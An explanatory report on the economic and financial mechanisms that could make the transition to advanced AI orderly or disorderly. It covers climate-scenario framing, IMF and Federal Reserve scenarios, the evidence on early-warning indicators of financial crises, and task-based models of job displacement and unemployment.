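# Will the Transition to Advanced AI Be Orderly or Disorderly? Mechanisms and Early Indicators

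## What makes a transition orderly or disorderly

Artificial intelligence (AI) already writes computer code, answers customers' questions and helps chemists find new drugs, and the companies that build it expect it to take over much more of the work people are paid to do. The transition to advanced AI is the period in which such systems spread through the economy and change who works, who owns what and what governments have to deal with. The transition is orderly if markets, contracts, public services and lawful ways of settling disputes keep working, however large the change. It is disorderly if the change overwhelms those institutions, so that people and firms adjust through defaults that set off further defaults, forced sales (sales made at any price to meet a debt or a withdrawal demand), emergency rule or violence.

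Whether the transition is orderly is a separate question from whether AI benefits people. If a few shareholders ended up with most of a country's income through enforceable contracts and properly enacted tax laws, the transition would be orderly, but many people would reasonably call it unjust. A stock-market crash is disorderly and can ruin hundreds of firms in a month, but the economy can still recover within two years and benefit more from AI than it did before.

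Speed is also distinct from order, although it affects order more directly. Bankruptcy courts can hear only so many cases a month, and unemployment offices can process only so many claims, so faster change is more likely to overwhelm them. But people can prepare for a fast change if they see it coming, and a slow change can still end in panic if lenders ignore it for ten years.

### Where the terms come from

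Central bankers use "disorderly" to describe how a price moves, regardless of where it ends up. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2015) tells member countries to intervene in currency markets if necessary to counter "disorderly conditions", such as "disruptive short-term movements" in the exchange rate. The same principles forbid members to manipulate their exchange rates to prevent a needed adjustment, so a government may smooth the adjustment but not block it. The European Central Bank used the word in the same sense in November 2025, when it listed "disorderly currency swings" among the risks to the euro area.

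The terms "orderly" and "disorderly", as a pair describing a whole economic transition, come from climate policy. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) is a group of central banks and financial supervisors that studies climate risk. Its *Call for Action Report* (2019) distinguished how much governments and firms do to move away from fossil fuels and cut emissions from "how smoothly and foreseeably the actions are taken". Only the second determines whether a transition is orderly or disorderly. Combining the two gives four scenarios, including a "hot house world" in which governments do little and climate change causes the damage.

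A year later, the NGFS (2020) gave dates and numbers for three of them. Warming stays below 2°C in both the orderly and the disorderly scenario. In the orderly one, governments act early and tighten their policies gradually. In the disorderly one, they introduce no new policies until 2030 and then have to cut emissions faster to reach the same target. The third scenario, the hot house world, has little transition risk because hardly anyone attempts a transition, but physical damage could cost up to a quarter of world output by 2100.

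The 2019 report also explains why a sudden transition costs more than a gradual one that ends in the same place. Owners of power stations and factories who get clear signals early can replace equipment as it wears out, but a switch without warning forces them to close plants that could have run for years. The plants lose their value, the owners lose capital and income, and the lenders hold riskier loans than they thought. When many investors reassess at once, falling prices and tighter credit reinforce each other. In the NGFS's short-term scenarios, published in May 2025 and covering three to five years, rapid and unexpected policy shifts cause severe financial stress because so much of the risk is concentrated in a few high-emission sectors.

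"Orderly" in these scenarios means smoother than the alternatives, with no fixed threshold. The 2020 set includes a very steep path to 1.5°C on which governments act at once. The network's modellers class this path as orderly if technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air is fully available, and as disorderly if that technology is scarce. Neither version involves delay, so the label there depends on how steep the change is relative to the means of coping with it. The NGFS (2023) later announced that its orderly scenarios "are now more disorderly", because of policy delays and the energy crisis that followed the war in Ukraine.

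The climate framework applies only partly to AI. Climate policy has a target and governments largely set the pace, whereas no one has set a target for AI, and its pace depends mostly on what developers build and customers buy. The framework's distinction between how much changes and how smoothly it changes still applies.

The word "orderly" has an older use in politics. The U.S. Congress passed the *Presidential Transition Act of 1963* to promote the "orderly transfer of the executive power" when one president's term ends and another's begins, with continuity "in the faithful execution of the laws". Even if the new president reverses every policy of the old one, the transfer is orderly as long as it follows the law and the government keeps functioning during it.

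### Working criteria

No agreed standard exists for calling an economic or political transition orderly. The table lists working criteria based on the three usages above, each with something an observer could count.

| Criterion | What to measure | What disorder would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Rehiring keeps up with job loss | Layoffs against hires; share of laid-off workers back in paid work after a year | Layoffs exceed hires for several quarters and long-term unemployment climbs |
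| Lenders can bear the defaults | Loan losses against provisions (money that lenders set aside in advance for bad loans) and against capital | Losses run through provisions and capital, and lenders fail or stop lending |
| Markets stay open | Gap between buyers' and sellers' prices; new bond sales; funds that suspend withdrawals | Sellers find no buyers, and sound firms cannot borrow |
| Payments work | Hours of outage; share of payments that settle on time | Wages and bank transfers fail for days |
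| No one needs an emergency rescue | Emergency central-bank loans, new state guarantees, nationalisations | Officials improvise support to stop a collapse |
| Office changes hands by scheduled lawful procedure | Dates of elections and handovers against the legal calendar | A postponed election, a refused handover or a coup |
| Governments obey courts | Share of adverse rulings that officials carry out, and how long they take | Open defiance of a final ruling |
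| Legislatures make the rules | Number and length of emergency decrees against ordinary statutes | Rule by decree that outlasts its original reason |
| Protest stays mostly peaceful | Share of protests with deaths, injuries or serious damage | Repeated riots, armed groups or lethal crackdowns |
| States do not use force on each other | Armed attacks, blockades, military deaths | Strikes on another country's territory, ships or data centres |

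Several of these need to be used with care. Layoffs alone, for example, can mislead. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, described an American labour market in which firms fired few people and created almost no new jobs. He called this a "delicate balance" that a shock could easily upset. Judged by layoffs alone, that market would have looked healthy, even though anyone who lost a job had a poor chance of finding another.

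A transition can include many defaults and still be orderly. Bankruptcy courts help keep it orderly by dividing a failed firm's assets among its creditors, and they can handle a wave of bankruptcies without much harm to anyone else. Disorder begins when lenders have set aside too little to cover their losses and make up the gap by refusing credit to customers who could have repaid.

The rescue criterion is the most debatable of the ten. Deposit insurance or unemployment benefits paid under existing rules count as signs of order, because these buffers are working as intended. A guarantee that ministers improvise during a crisis is evidence that the existing buffers were too small. But an early rescue may prevent a much worse collapse, so an observer should record it as a near miss rather than as equivalent to a bank run.

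The criteria can also conflict. A government that closes the banks by decree to stop a run protects the payment system but bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Outcomes can also differ between countries, with one meeting every criterion while its neighbour fails most of them. Disorder is therefore best treated as a matter of degree. A transition is more disorderly the more criteria it fails, the longer it fails them, and the more people are affected.

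### Leverage, private credit and diffusion

How far a financial loss spreads depends heavily on leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold assets. Leverage is usually measured as assets divided by the owner's own capital. A fund that holds $100 million of shares, bought with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of loans, has a leverage of 10. If the shares fall by 5 percent, the fund holds $95 million of shares against the same $90 million of debt, so it has lost half its capital and its leverage has risen to 19. In general, when assets fall by *x* percent, an owner with leverage *L* loses *L* times *x* percent of their capital, and a fall of 1/*L* eliminates all of it.

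The fund's loss matters less to other investors than the sales that follow. If the fund's lenders insist on a leverage of 10, its remaining $5 million can support only $50 million of assets, so it has to sell $45 million of shares into a falling market. These forced sales lower the price for every other holder. An investor without debt would have lost 5 percent and could have kept its shares.

Non-bank lenders are involved as well as banks. These are funds, insurers and finance companies that lend or invest without taking insured deposits. In private credit, which is part of this business, funds lend directly to companies and the loans do not trade on public markets, so outsiders have no market price to show them that a borrower is in trouble. The fund's investors may also be able to ask for their money back before the borrowers have to repay. The ECB wanted the industry to resolve these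 two weaknesses, opacity and mismatched timing, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Investment Boom Could Heighten Financial Risks in the Eurozone*.

In the same article, the ECB estimates that losses on loans to private credit funds would cost banks at most 1.3 percent of their capital, since the loans are fairly small and the banks are first in line for repayment. That is reassuring about direct losses but leaves out indirect ones. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, adds that banks could suffer through their strong links with non-banks even if they own few AI-related assets.

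Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across firms and households, and it can lag far behind what the technology can do for a long time. As Barr points out, electric power made factories much more productive only after owners redesigned their buildings, which took decades. Manufacturers that adopt a new technology often become less productive at first, while they retrain staff and rearrange work, and only those that persist come out ahead. Diffusion is also uneven. In a December 2025 survey by the US Census Bureau, 17 percent of businesses reported using AI, compared with about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees. An AI system that can do a job has no effect on employment until a manager decides to use it, so forecasts of capability alone are rather weak evidence about whether the transition will be orderly.

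### The IMF's scenario exercise

In December 2025 the IMF and the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative at the University of Virginia held a two-day workshop on this gap between capability and use. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, April 2026) presents the results. The second day was a closed scenario exercise with about 50 participants. An appendix lists about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts, in six groups of seven or eight. The outside experts came from organizations including the Federal Reserve Board, Google DeepMind, the RAND Corporation and several universities.

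All groups worked from the same assumption that AI would reach the level of human experts within five years and be technically able to do most cognitive and physical tasks by the early 2030s. The organisers took this timetable from the heads of leading AI companies, and it is much faster than the median economic forecast. They fixed it so that the discussion would not turn into an argument about what AI can do.

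The groups then worked through two paths for the spread of AI. On the baseline path, adoption is slow and patchy. Many countries restrict AI and protect jobs, professions keep their licensing rules, data centres run short of power, and part of the public turns against the technology. On the runaway path, private firms drive adoption with hardly any regulation, robots build more robots, and some companies operate with few employees or none. Each group first worked out what would happen if policy did not change. A second session covered how governments might respond, mainly through taxes, social protection and financial supervision.

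Participants expected widespread displacement (the loss of jobs or paid tasks to AI) on both paths, with more of it coming early on the runaway path. On the baseline path, licences, unions and political influence protect older workers, so younger and less experienced people carry more of the risk, and some of them stop looking for work. This matters for the first criterion in the table because people who have stopped looking do not count as unemployed. The official unemployment rate could stay moderate even if many people had been pushed out of the labour market.

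Participants judged the net effect on prices uncertain, because AI pushes them in both directions. Prices fall when automation lets the economy produce more and when displaced workers spend less, but they rise when firms invest heavily in the technology. As an example of the upward pressure, Barr describes new data centres competing for electricity that the grid cannot deliver, and considers the AI boom unlikely to be a reason for lowering interest rates. If so, a central bank could face rising layoffs and rising prices together, and lower rates would help only with the layoffs.

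The groups traced two kinds of financial damage. The first comes from mass job loss on the runaway path, which weakens household finances and causes losses at banks with many consumer loans. The second comes from the investment boom. Firms borrow to build equipment that newer equipment may soon make obsolete, lenders struggle to judge what the collateral will be worth, and a few technology companies account for a growing share of everyone's exposure. Expectations can also exceed actual productivity, and asset prices then fall when investors notice. Barhoumi and colleagues stress that much of this could happen during the transition, well before the economy settles into a new pattern.

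The exercise collected informed judgments and is not a forecast. Participants attached no probabilities to the two paths, and the findings on jobs, prices and finance come from the session in which they assumed that governments would do nothing new, although real governments rarely go five years without acting. Participants also came disproportionately from one institution. The groups discussed politics less than economics, although they did expect pressure to restrict immigration on the runaway path and more international tension over energy and raw materials. The exercise's strength is that it holds capability constant and shows how much remains to be decided.

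The slow path includes a financial bust, which is described in an appendix. In the organisers' baseline, returns from AI disappoint in 2027, investors begin to doubt the leading laboratories' projections, and firms that financed data centres with debt and shares face "a reckoning". The bust was an input to the discussion, not a finding, but the organisers evidently thought that slow diffusion could protect workers and still hurt lenders.

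### Barr's three scenarios and the two routes to disorder

The IMF exercise had no scenario in which AI itself stops improving, but Barr's February 2026 speech includes one, along with two in which the technology lives up to its promise.

In Barr's first scenario, the change is large but orderly by the criteria above. AI spreads gradually, perhaps a little faster than earlier technologies of similar breadth, such as electricity or the personal computer. Productivity grows at least as strongly as in the late 1990s. Some occupations shrink and new ones appear. Unemployment may rise for a while because workers' skills do not match the vacancies, but then training catches up and real wages rise.

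The second is a "jobless boom". Capabilities grow exponentially, and firms adopt them quickly. AI agents, which pursue a goal with little supervision, replace many professional and service workers, while robots and driverless vehicles replace many factory and transport workers. New companies with radically different business models displace those that cannot adapt. Layoffs soar, and a large part of the population eventually becomes "essentially unemployable", even though the economy is richer than ever.

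In the third scenario, progress stalls. Developers run out of training data, electricity or capital, or an investment bust cuts off their funding. AI might still spread to every office, as email did, but productivity gains are modest and fade. Barr argues that the main risk then moves from the labour market to the financial sector, because companies will have built and borrowed to meet demand that never arrives.

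Barr offers two precedents. In the early 1890s, bankruptcies among prominent American railroads damaged banks' loans. This left the banking system more fragile when the Panic of 1893 came, though it did not trigger the panic. A century later, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed, and WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt during the largest wave of corporate bond defaults since the 1930s. Barr still treats the fibre-optic bust as the more limited of the two, so even a very large wave of bond defaults does not have to end in a banking panic.

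The second and third scenarios show two ways disorder could arise: AI succeeds faster than workers, households and governments can adjust, or it earns less than investors had counted on. A jobless boom would still be orderly if a legislature passed new income support in time and the courts and payment systems kept working, though Barr thinks this would be very hard to manage. A bust would still be orderly if most of the losses fell on shareholders who had not borrowed. Barr points out that most of the large technology companies now investing are hugely profitable, unlike many firms in the dot-com boom. This supports the milder outcome, but it leaves open how much of the construction is financed with debt.

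The second route can lead to a bust even if the technology advances rapidly, and here the IMF's baseline is a useful correction to Barr. In that scenario, AI reaches expert level on schedule, but customers adopt it too slowly to pay for the data centres, so the firms that financed them get into trouble.

ECB officials warned of both routes in the same week of November 2026. On the 16th, the bank warned of an "abrupt repricing" and big losses if investors' mood about AI soured, as reported in eNCA's *ECB warns of market risks if AI boom stalls* (2026). Its review gave three reasons: share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations, AI firms are adding debt, and circular financing, in which a supplier funds the customer who buys its products, makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is. On the 20th, Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026) reported a warning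 from ECB official Cornelia Holthausen that rapid advances in the technology pose several risks to financial stability.

As of February 2026, Barr judged that research best fitted a scenario of gradual adoption, with little effect on total employment and early signs of harm to young workers in some exposed occupations, but did not rule out more extreme scenarios. That judgment is hard to update because the same observation can point in opposite directions. Rising AI share prices would make a bust look less likely but could be a bad sign for jobs. A bust and job losses could also happen together. If a new generation of chips and models lets firms replace staff quickly, it may also make older data centres worthless as collateral, leaving households and lenders in trouble at the same time.

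## How to judge an early indicator

An early indicator is an observable change that comes before the outcome and is more likely on one path than on the other. Many popular measures of AI progress differ little between paths. Benchmark scores, which record how well AI systems do on standard tests, show that change is coming, but they would have been much the same on both paths of the IMF exercise, which differed only in how AI spread.

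A useful indicator also has to come early enough for someone to act. A legislature needs at least months to extend unemployment insurance, and a bank that must raise capital would much rather do so before its share price falls. Frequent publication helps for the same reason, since an annual statistic gives only about five readings in a five-year transition. Some of the most informative figures, such as the make-up of a country's foreign debt, have often come out only once a year.

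Finally, an indicator should be hard to game. A developer can train a model for a particular test, and a borrower can keep its reported debt low by signing off-balance-sheet commitments, which are binding promises to pay later that it has not yet booked as debt. Even without gaming, people's reactions to an indicator can make it less reliable. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, pointed out that governments and creditors may respond to a published warning and avert the crisis, making the indicator look wrong. Traders can also focus on one number and cause a crisis that would not otherwise have happened.

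### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio measures how well a signal separates the two paths. It is the probability of seeing the signal if disorder is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the transition will be orderly:

*likelihood ratio = P(signal | disorder) / P(signal | order)*

A ratio of 1 means that the signal is useless for this purpose, however dramatic it looks. To update a belief, an observer multiplies the odds by the ratio:

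*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

Suppose an observer starts with a 30 percent probability of disorder, and a certain signal appears before 60 percent of disorderly transitions and 20 percent of orderly ones. Out of 100 such cases, 30 are disorderly and 18 of those show the signal, while 70 are orderly and 14 of those show it. So 18 of the 32 cases with the signal are disorderly, and the probability of disorder rises to about 56 percent. The same result follows from multiplying the starting odds of 3 to 7 by the likelihood ratio of 3 (60 percent divided by 20 percent), which gives 9 to 7.

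The absence of the signal when it should have appeared is also evidence, because 12 disorderly cases and 56 orderly ones then remain, and the probability of a disorderly transition falls to about 18 percent.

Suppose a second signal appears, with the same 60 and 20 percent rates. If it is independent of the first on each path, the observer can multiply the odds by 3 again and reach a probability of 79 percent. Suppose instead that the first signal was a jump in data-centre builders' borrowing costs, the second is a fall in their share prices, and both followed the same bad earnings report. Once the first has appeared, the second is likely on either path, say 90 percent of the time before disorder and 80 percent otherwise. Its ratio is then 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the probability rises only from 56 to 59 percent. An observer who treats twenty such signals as independent could easily become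 far too confident.

### How well warnings of financial crises have worked

Economists can test signals against dozens of past financial crises. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed what became known as the signals approach. It tracked 15 monthly indicators, including exports, share prices and foreign-exchange reserves, in 20 countries from 1970 to 1995, and counted 72 currency crises. It defined a crisis as a month in which a weighted measure of currency depreciation and reserve losses rose more than three standard deviations above its average. An indicator gave a signal when it passed a threshold, such as the most extreme 10 percent of a country's own history. The signal was good if a crisis followed within 24 months and false if none did.

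One way to set an indicator's threshold is to minimise its noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of calm months with a false signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a correct one. This is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.25 means a likelihood ratio of 4.

*Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky 2000) extended the method to 25 countries and to banking crises. The best monthly indicator of both currency and banking crises was the real exchange rate, which signals a crisis when a currency is far above its trend after adjusting for prices. A currency crisis followed 62 percent of its signals, but a banking crisis followed only 24 percent. The indicator's likelihood ratio was lower for banking crises. Banking crises were also much rarer, and when an event is rare enough, even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms.

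These results come from the same data the researchers used to set the thresholds, which makes any method look better than it is. They were also hard to reproduce. In the original study, 13 of 14 indicators gave at least one signal before half or more of the crises. When Edison repeated the exercise with revised data in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (2000), only 7 did.

Berg and Pattillo ran a harder test. They set the thresholds using data up to April 1995 and asked how well the method would have warned of the 1997 Asian crisis. They counted an alarm whenever a combined index put the probability of a crisis above 25 percent. A crisis followed 37 percent of alarms and 24 percent of months without an alarm, so the method did better than guessing, but it missed most of the pre-crisis months. With the cutoff at 50 percent, five of the six alarms were right, but they covered only 5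 of the 122 pre-crisis months.

Later work concentrated on credit. *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises* (Drehmann 2013), from the Bank for International Settlements, tested an indicator called the credit gap. This is the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and that ratio's long-run trend. The trend at each date uses only data available up to then, so an official could have calculated something close to it at the time. With a warning threshold of 2 percentage points, the gap predicted 91 percent of crises but gave false signals in about 44 percent of calm periods. With a threshold of 10 points, it predicted 70 percent of crises and gave false signals in about 15 percent of calm periods.

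Those figures cover credit from all lenders. A gap based on bank credit alone caught only 48 percent of crises at the 10-point threshold. It missed the build-up in Britain before 2008, when much of the credit growth came from outside the banks. This matters for AI because non-bank lenders now finance part of the boom. Drehmann and Juselius (2013), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, also required signals to be stable and to come at the right time. The credit gap did consistently well on those tests, and so did the debt service ratio, which compares borrowers' debt payments with their incomes.

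*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) combined credit growth with asset prices, using data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. A country is in the business "red zone" when business debt has risen by more than about 9 percent of GDP in three years and real share prices have risen by roughly 30 percent or more. The household version uses household debt and house prices. Credit growth alone predicted little, but the probability of a crisis within three years was 45 percent for countries in the business red zone.

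The table compares these results. The likelihood ratios follow from the published rates and counts.

| Signal | Data | Caught | False alarms | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvalued currency, for currency crises (Reinhart and colleagues) | 25 countries, 87 crises | 58% of crises | 38% of signals | 4.5 |
| Overvalued currency, for banking crises (Reinhart and colleagues) | 25 countries, 29 crises | 52% of crises | 76% of signals | 2.9 |
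| Combined index on new data (Berg and Pattillo) | 23 countries, from May 1995 | 25% of pre-crisis months | 63% of alarms | 1.7 |
| Total credit gap above 10 points (Drehmann) | 39 economies, 33 crises | 70% of crises | 15% of calm periods | 4.5 |
| Business red zone (Greenwood and colleagues) | 42 countries, 50 crises | 40% of crises | 55% of red-zone years | 3.7 |
| Household red zone (Greenwood and colleagues) | 42 countries, 44 crises | 48% of crises | 63% of red-zone years | 3.1 |

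The ratios were mostly around 3 to 4.5 when researchers fitted the method to past crises, and much lower in the only real test on new data. So the ratio of 3 in the worked example is about the best an observer can hope for.

Some warnings that are scored as false alarms are still informative. Drehmann notes that the credit gap sometimes signalled a crisis four or five years ahead, which counts as an error under a three-year rule. Germany had no crisis after its warning around 2000, but its banks came under enough stress to justify extra capital. Greenwood and colleagues argue that officials should ignore such warnings only if acting on a false alarm does far more harm than missing a crisis.

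The red zone also gives time to act. When a crisis followed, the business signal had first appeared 2.9 years earlier on average. But the signal depends on three years of growth, and an AI boom could go from start to bust faster than that. It also measures a whole country's debt, so heavy borrowing by a few technology firms might not show up. A country's own signal can also miss danger from abroad. Germany was nowhere near the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it. Adding that global information put Germany's estimated probability of a crisis within three years at 37 percent, and the crisis came in 2008.

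### The objection that AI has few precedents

These ratios all come from counting past cases, and there are no past transitions to advanced AI to count. Berg and Pattillo raised a similar doubt about currency crises, asking whether crises in different countries and decades were alike enough for past ones to help predict new ones. With so few crises and so many candidate indicators, a researcher can also find an indicator that fits past crises by luck.

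*Currency and Banking Crises* (Kaminsky, 1998) examined 102 crises in 20 countries and concluded that the Asian crises of 1997 were not of a new kind. Like earlier crises, they struck economies that were already in distress, although many people said afterwards that they were new and that no one could have forecast them. The same reasoning applies fairly well to an AI bust. The data centres are new, but a lender that loses more than its capital on them fails in the same way as one that lost it on railways.

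The reply is much weaker for job loss and politics. No country has automated a large share of its office work within five years, so the relevant likelihood ratios are guesses. The longer historical record is limited evidence for an orderly transition, because a society can eventually absorb a technology after a very disorderly start. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) takes comfort from the fact that societies eventually learned to govern disruptive technologies such as the printing press and nuclear weapons, but the paper's own account of printing includes the Reformation and decades of adjustment.

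Makrehchi also proposes five tests of whether AI is a continuation of past technology or a break with it. Three bear on the size and speed of the change: whether performance stays predictable, whether systems improve themselves without human oversight, and whether computing power and energy still limit growth. The other two are more closely related to orderliness: whether audits and incident reporting keep reducing harm, and whether labour markets, schools and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. The last test nearly describes disorder itself, so a clear result may come too late to act on.

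An observer who has to guess the ratio should try several values. If the signal in the worked example appeared in 50 percent of disorderly run-ups and 30 percent of orderly ones, it would raise the probability of disorder from 30 percent to only 42 percent, rather than 56 percent. A conclusion that would change between those two figures is not reliable.

### Real interest rates as a test case

Real interest rates, meaning interest rates minus expected inflation, look like an attractive indicator. Bond prices change every minute, and a company cannot easily manipulate them with a press release. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that long-term real rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they expect it to make everyone rich or kill everyone.

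A standard formula in economics shows why:

*r = ρ + γg + h*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *γ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and *h* is the yearly probability of extinction. If *ρ* is 1 percent, *γ* is 1, *g* is 2 percent and *h* is zero, the real rate is 3 percent. If people expect growth of 10 percent instead, they have less reason to save because they will be richer anyway, and the rate has to rise to 11 percent to persuade them to lend. If expected growth stays at 2 percent but people see a 5 percent chance of extinction each year, they also have less reason to save, and the rate is 8 percent. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that such beliefs should affect even US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

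In the post on which they based the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They thought that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

Critics have disputed the link between AI and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. This matters if growth brings goods that nobody can buy today. People who expect a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to life might save more to afford it, which would push rates down. The claim that fear of extinction would raise rates is also open to doubt. Someone who borrows to spend before doomsday has to repay if it does not come, so a cautious person might plan for survival and keep saving.

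*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) also predicts higher interest rates, but for a different reason. In its model, households compete to be wealthy when transformative AI arrives, and they accept lower returns on productive capital to do so. Interest rates can differ from the return on that capital, and they could rise well before any breakthrough. If that is right, a rise in rates shows what people believe about AI, and those beliefs may be mistaken.

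In April 2026 Barhoumi and colleagues found only limited evidence in real interest rates that markets expected extremely fast growth soon. Higher yields in 2026 would not by themselves overturn that judgment, because yields also rise when lenders demand compensation for expected inflation and when governments that borrow heavily compete with other borrowers for savings. Comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-protected ones removes most of the effect of inflation. The effect of public debt is harder to remove, but if AI were the main cause, real yields should also rise in countries with little public debt.

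Real interest rates, even if measured perfectly, would do little to distinguish an orderly transition from a disorderly one. They should rise before a well-managed boom, a jobless boom, or a catastrophe that investors foresee, and they would probably fall in an investment bust. High rates therefore suggest that investors expect a large change, but they may be about as likely before an orderly transition as before a disorderly one (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

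Higher interest rates can, however, help to cause disorder. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that rates could rise before the growth arrives, which would hurt governments with large debts. A government that owes 100 percent of GDP and refinances all of it at rates 2 points higher pays an extra 2 percent of GDP a year, while the tax revenue from AI may still be years away. The gap between interest rates and growth is therefore a better indicator than the rate alone, because borrowers are in trouble if rates rise and growth does not, even if the growth comes later.

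### Korinek's symptoms of an AI take-off

*Financial Stability Challenges in the Age of AI*, by the economist Anton Korinek (2025), lists signs of an AI take-off, a phase of rapid and self-reinforcing progress in AI capabilities. The first signs are rapid advances in what AI can do and a flow of money, chips, talent and energy into AI, with effects on finance and prices. Later signs include faster science in other fields, a fall in the relative value of mental work, and rapid economic growth with higher interest rates. Korinek lists the financial strains of a take-off separately. He leads the University of Virginia initiative that helped to organise the IMF exercise.

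The list describes a take-off, which could be orderly or disorderly. The table sorts the items by how much each would help an observer tell the two apart. The ratings are judgments, since no one has measured the ratios.

| Symptom | When | Separates the paths? | What would make it more informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, chips, talent and energy flow into AI | Early | Weakly | How much of the money is borrowed, and from whom |
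| Prices and quantities of inputs and outputs shift | Early | Weakly | Whether shortages spread into general inflation |
| AI capabilities advance rapidly | Early | No | Evidence on adoption and on how firms use the technology |
| Science speeds up in other fields | Later | No | Little; this would be welcome on either path |
| Mental work loses value relative to physical work | Later | Partly | Whether displaced workers find other paid work |
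| Output grows rapidly and interest rates rise | Later | Weakly | Whether incomes and tax revenue keep up with debt payments |
| Company revenues shift suddenly | During take-off | Partly | How much debt the losing companies carry |
| Tax revenue falls and public debt becomes hard to sustain | During take-off | Yes | Whether a government can still borrow and pay benefits |
| Households, firms and governments default more often | Late | Yes | Losses compared with lenders' capital |
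| Political discontent makes financial risks worse | Can come early or late | Yes, if institutions start to give way | Whether disputes stay within the law |

Early symptoms are weak evidence of whether the transition will be orderly or disorderly, and most of the stronger evidence comes late. Rising defaults, for example, are strong evidence of a disorderly transition, but by the time they appear, lenders may already be cutting credit.

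A rise in the relative value of physical work is an ambiguous indicator. It could be good news at first, because displaced office workers would have other work to move into, although many could not easily become electricians. But Korinek expects robots that can build more robots to follow soon, and if that happens, a healthy market for manual labour would be a poor guide to the next few years.

Early indicators can be more informative in pairs. Greenwood and colleagues found that credit growth predicted crises much better when asset prices had also risen sharply. For AI, a rise in data-centre spending and a rise in the share financed by debt are likely to be more informative together than either is alone. The same goes for a drop in hiring for office jobs and longer spells of unemployment. Nobody has tested these pairs on an AI transition, so a sensible observer would give each pair a modest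 likelihood ratio, perhaps 1.5 or 2, and revise it as cases accumulate across industries and countries.

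## How fast jobs are lost and how fast workers find new ones

A labour market can cope with a lot of displacement if people who lose their jobs quickly find other paid work (reabsorption). AI takes over tasks people used to do, but it can also create work for them by making goods cheaper or introducing new kinds of task.

### The task model

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the standard framework in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a large set of tasks. Only people can do some of these, and firms give the rest to people or machines, whichever costs less. A new technology then changes the demand for labour in three ways:

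1. Displacement: machines become the cheaper way to do some tasks, so people do a smaller share of the total.
2. The productivity effect: production costs fall, customers buy more, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do.
3. New tasks: the technology creates work that people do better at first, as computers did for programmers.

In the simplest version of the model, customers spend the same amount on every task, and total pay is

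*total pay = share of tasks done by people × output*

Suppose people do 80 out of 100 tasks, and AI then takes over 8 of those 80. Total pay would fall by 10 percent if output stayed the same, but output rises by roughly the fraction of tasks automated times the logarithm of the ratio of the old cost to the new cost. If AI does the 8 tasks for 30 percent less than people did, output rises by about 3 percent and total pay still falls by 7 percent. If AI does them for 90 percent less, output rises by 20 percent and total pay rises by 8 percent. Total pay stays the same if the saving is about 73 percent.

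So mediocre automation can be worse for workers than excellent automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for those that replace people without saving much money. New tasks can make up part of the loss. If people in the 30 percent case take on enough new work to do 76 of the 100 tasks, total pay falls by only 2 percent.

The productivity effect also depends on who gets the savings. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, Raghuram Rajan and Akhil Rajan describe a future in which a few AI companies charge high prices and keep most of the gains. Their customers still lay off office workers, who then compete for jobs as waiters and gardeners and push down wages in those jobs. If AI companies compete hard, their customers can cut prices and expand, which creates jobs elsewhere. The Rajans think current trends make the competitive outcome more likely.

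New tasks for workers have not always made up for the work lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that between 1947 and 1987 automation reduced US labour demand by 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017 the figures were 0.70 and 0.35 percent. Because no one counts tasks directly, they inferred these numbers from labour's share of income in each industry, so the change between the two periods is more reliable than the exact figures.

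The effect on workers also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Barhoumi and colleagues summarise research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on expertise. Satellite navigation took over the expert part of taxi driving, so more people could do the job, but pay stagnated or fell. When proofreading software took over a simple part of editing, the remaining work became more expert and better paid, but fewer people did it. Wage data alone would therefore be misleading for both occupations.

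### From job loss to unemployment

Unemployment depends on two monthly flows. The separation rate, *s*, is the share of employed people who become unemployed in a month. The job-finding rate, *f*, is the share of unemployed people who find work. Unemployment is steady when as many people enter it as leave it, which happens when

*unemployment rate = s / (s + f)*

If the monthly separation rate, *s*, is 1.5 percent and the monthly job-finding rate, *f*, is 30 percent, unemployment settles at 1.5/31.5, or 4.8 percent. If separations rise to 2 percent and job-finding drops to 25 percent, it settles at 2/27, or 7.4 percent. Both changes look small, and the average spell without work lengthens only from 3.3 months to 4. Unemployment moves about 85 percent of the way to its new level within six months.

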